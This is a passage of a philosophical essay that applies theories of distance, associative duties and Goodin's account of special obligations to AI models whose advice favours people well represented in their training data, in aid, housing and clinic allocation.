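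The duty to help is usually determinate in near cases and usually not in far ones, which could explain why distance seems to matter. But if a stranded climber on another continent phones a stranger by mistake and asks them to alert the rescue service, the duty is determinate despite the distance. The many homeless people in the stranger's own city are near, but the stranger still has to choose whom to help and how. Kamm's machine makes both cases determinate, so Igneski's distinction gives no reason to favour the nearer child.

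The freedom to choose whom to help could still hurt people who rarely appear in models' training data. Suppose that 1,000 donors have $100 each and may give it to either of two equally needy districts. If they choose independently, both districts will probably receive something. If they all follow the same model's advice, and it always recommends the district that appears more often in its training data, that district gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. No donor has violated an imperfect duty, but the donors' freedom to choose is no reason for a model to send them all to the same district.

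Miller and Igneski both limit how much one person must do, but neither claims that a distant person's hunger is less bad. An agency dividing a fixed budget therefore cannot use either view to justify giving distant people less.

### Members and outsiders

Most people also think that they owe more to family and friends than to strangers. Scheffler (1994), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, calls these special duties "associative duties" and says people claim them for many kinds of group, from families and nations to unions and gangs. A person may have to help a brother before a stranger, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent. Some people also think it would be wrong to harm a brother in circumstances where harming a stranger would be permissible.

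Some duties depend on relationships, so a sister overseas comes before a stranger next door. These duties give no reason to prefer the nearer of two strangers.

Scheffler sets out an objection on behalf of people outside a group. Suppose that A, B and C are strangers who owe one another the same. A and B then join a group whose members must put each other first. C's claims on A and B become weaker, while their claims on C stay the same. This gives A and B a second advantage over C, on top of the rewards of membership. The objection is stronger if A and B are also richer than C. Forming a group with other poor people would not answer it, because the rich would still owe each other more than they owed the poor.

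A defender of associative duties can reply that close relationships are among the greatest goods in life, and that people could not have them without a commitment to put each other first. Scheffler says the likely response is that this shows what members gain, and one still has to weigh their gains against what outsiders lose. He notes that the objection applies to rich families who lavish money on one another as well as to rich nations that ignore poverty elsewhere, though it may seem strongest against the nations. Scheffler does not try to settle whether associative duties are genuine. Even if they are, they bind the members of a relationship and do not make outsiders' suffering less bad.

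### The patient on nobody's list

Governments commonly put their own citizens first, and many people regard this as a larger version of loyalty to friends. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, disagrees, partly because international law sometimes requires a state to treat foreigners better than its own citizens. A state may dam a river or allow factory fumes when this harms its own citizens, but not when it harms people across the border. If shared nationality strengthened every duty, citizens should be better protected in these cases too.

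Goodin explains special duties to compatriots as general duties assigned to particular people for efficiency. If hundreds of bathers tried to save one drowning swimmer, they would get in each other's way, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with one doctor each than with a small share of every doctor's time. National borders similarly match each person to a government. This is one way for a strictly impartial theory to allow partiality, a possibility that *The special obligations objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) explores for utilitarianism.

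The arrangement is fair only if everybody has a protector. Goodin imagines a hospital patient who, through a clerical error, is not on any doctor's list. All the doctors are then responsible for that patient. Refugees are in a similar position, as are people whose government cannot or will not protect them. Goodin concludes that it is wrong for a state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have no advocate. If some states have too few resources for the people assigned to them, other states should help or resources should be redistributed. Because the present assignment works so badly, Goodin thinks giving priority to compatriots is often, and perhaps usually, wrong.

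When everyone shares a responsibility, it may go unmet in practice. Goodin concedes that refugees have a claim on states as a whole but not on any particular state. Singer argues that a passer-by at the pond is no less obliged to act because other people are standing around doing nothing. Similarly, if £5 from every comfortable person would be enough for the refugees, £5 is not necessarily enough from someone who knows that most of the others will give nothing. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse the gaps in its data on the grounds that its competitors might fill them.

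### Doubtful help and greater need

Doubt about whether help will work is a good reason to give less, even if everyone matters equally. Singer accepts in *Outsiders* that distance can affect how certain a donor is that aid will reach the right person and do some good. The usual adjustment is to multiply the benefit by the probability of achieving it. In the example of the two grants, the herders stood to gain 1,000 units and the town 600. If there is a 50% chance that the herders' grant will achieve nothing, its expected benefit is 500, and an agency that counts everybody equally should fund the town.

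That holds only if the agency cannot find out more. Suppose a visit to the herders would settle whether their grant would work. Half the time, the agency would learn that the grant would work, and could fund it and gain 1,000 units. The rest of the time, it would fund the town and gain 600. The average is 800, compared with 600 for funding the town without a visit, so the visit is worth making if it costs less than 200 units' worth of help. When the doubt comes from thin data, the agency should consider collecting better data before it turns the herders down.

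Some cautious funders judge each project by the low end of its likely results rather than by its expected benefit. The low end is zero for the herders and close to 600 for a well-surveyed town. This rule would rank the herders lower even if their grant had a 90 per cent chance of success and an expected benefit of 900. Groups would lose out mainly because they had been surveyed less.

Priority to the worse off, the extra moral weight that impartiality allows for people with worse lives, works in the opposite direction. With the weights that Layard and Oparina derived from their British survey, a unit for someone at 3 on the life satisfaction scale counts

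(5 / 3)^0.48 = 1.28

times as much as a unit for someone at 5. If the herders are at 3 and the townspeople at 5, the doubtful grant's score rises from 500 to about 640 on the town's scale, and the herders win after all.

To the extent that national income shows who is in need, a larger expected benefit and priority for the worse off could each justify the large models' preference for professors in poorer countries. Neither supports the small models' preference for the Global North, because an email reaches Addis Ababa as reliably as Berlin.

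The two considerations conflict over housing, where most of the models that Pokharel and colleagues tested favoured the household at lower risk of becoming homeless again. Suppose longer-term housing prevents homelessness for 60 of every 100 lower-risk households and 45 of every 100 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk households should still come first if preventing homelessness for one of them counts more than 1.33 times (60 / 45) as much as preventing it for a lower-risk household. That depends on how badly off the higher-risk households are and how much priority the city gives to people who are worse off.

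The other patterns are harder to defend. A clinic that always delays the patient whose time is priced lower cannot justify this by uncertainty, because the wait is equally certain for both patients, and giving priority to the worse off would favour the poorer one. Uncertainty can explain why a model might underestimate the urgency of symptoms described in Fon, but an interpreter could resolve it within minutes.

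### Whose nearness a model may count

If partiality is sometimes justified, it matters whose partiality a model's answer reflects. A parent who asks how to save for a daughter's school fees is entitled to a helpful answer, even if the same money could do more good in Malawi. Helping does not mean the model has given the daughter extra moral weight, because it is assisting with a choice that most moral views leave to the parent. Singer's full principle would permit much less of this spending, but the parent would be the one failing in a duty.

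An official who asks which of several villages should get a well is in a different position. The official's job is to serve all the villages, so the model should give no weight to the official's love for a cousin in one of them. On Goodin's account, the official may put the district's own residents ahead of people elsewhere, as long as someone is looking after those other people. An international relief agency serves everyone in need and must not favour any one country's citizens. The right degree of partiality therefore depends on the role the user is acting in, and the model can ask if the role is unclear.

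A model has no family or neighbours, but it does have users and a developer, and its work for a user resembles a lawyer's work for a client. Goodin, citing work on legal ethics, holds that lawyers may do their utmost for a client only if everyone has legal representation. Most of the very poor have no AI model to represent them. If a landlord uses a model to draft an eviction notice and the tenant has never been online, the model's one-sided help cannot be justified by the usual excuse that the other side has help too.

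Guidance for AI systems gives some protection to people other than the user. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but not to represent that party's interests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) counts an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours its user at the expense of society, or its developer at the expense of the user or society. Both standards allow a model to work for its user, but they give less protection to people who never come up in the conversation than to people the model can see are affected.

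A developer owes paying customers the service they paid for. That contract covers how well the model serves them, but it gives their interests no extra weight when the model ranks patients or villages for somebody else. Customers and developers are also in much the same position as A and B in Scheffler's example, and people who are offline are in C's position. Giving poor people a weaker free model would help them, but it would not remove the objection, just as C's membership of a poorer group did not remove it.

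None of these views justifies favouring people for their nearness to the typical writer of the training text. Kamm's permission belongs to a person deciding what to give up in their own life, and associative duties belong to the members of a relationship. When a ministry in Nairobi divides its budget, people who wrote web pages in Ohio are not making the decision and have no special tie to the ministry. If the model favours places those writers knew well, its answers reflect a partiality that nobody involved in the decision is entitled to.

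### Absence from the data as a kind of distance

Being missing from a dataset is not the same as being far away. A herder who lives 5 kilometres from a user in Nairobi may be almost absent from the data, while a Londoner almost 7,000 kilometres away is well represented. The table shows what counts as a reason to do less for someone under each view, and whether missing data provides that reason.

| View | Accepted reason for doing less | Does missing data provide it? |
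|---|---|---|
| Singer | Helping would cost something comparably important, or would do less good | Only if it leaves real doubt about the benefit |
| Kamm | The person and the means of helping are far away | No |
| Miller | The helper has done enough, and has not encountered an emergency | No |
| Igneski | No particular action for a particular person is required | No, if the model must choose between named groups |
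| Scheffler's associative duties | Someone else has a closer relationship with the helper | No |
| Goodin | Someone else is responsible for the person and able to help | No |

The closest thing to a defence of discounting underrepresented people comes from a theory that Goodin rejects. That theory treats a society as an arrangement for mutual benefit, in which members have special duties only to those whose cooperation benefits them. Someone could argue similarly that writers, raters and users shaped a language model, so perhaps it should serve them first, and people who contributed nothing have no grounds for complaint.

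Goodin's objections to the theory also apply here. Countries often deny rights to guest workers who contribute a great deal, and most people think it right to support those whose disabilities mean they will never contribute as much as they receive. So contribution does not determine who counts as a member, and most people would not want it to. Contribution is also a poor description of who is in the data. The women in the Burkina Faso clinic registers supplied useful information without writing a word, and most people whose web pages trained a model never agreed to cooperate in anything. If contributors do deserve a reward, a developer could pay them, but their contribution would not justify counting a herder's illness for less when a clinic decides whom to treat.

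On all these views, it would therefore be wrong to give people less moral weight only because data about them is missing. A model that underestimates how much a grant would help the herders has made an error, but an agency that had no way of knowing better may be blameless. The views differ on how much effort the agency or the developer must put into avoiding such errors. Singer would have them keep improving the data as long as that did more good than the alternatives. Miller's limit is meant to protect people from ruining their own lives, so it does little to excuse a company that could afford a survey.

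Goodin's hospital example fits omission best. A clerical error has left a patient off every doctor's list, and every doctor who learns of it has a reason to act. A developer that sells a model for allocating aid has also accepted part of the job, much as a lifeguard does. It would then owe the people in the agency's area a working way to get onto the list, whether or not they have ever written anything a model could learn from.
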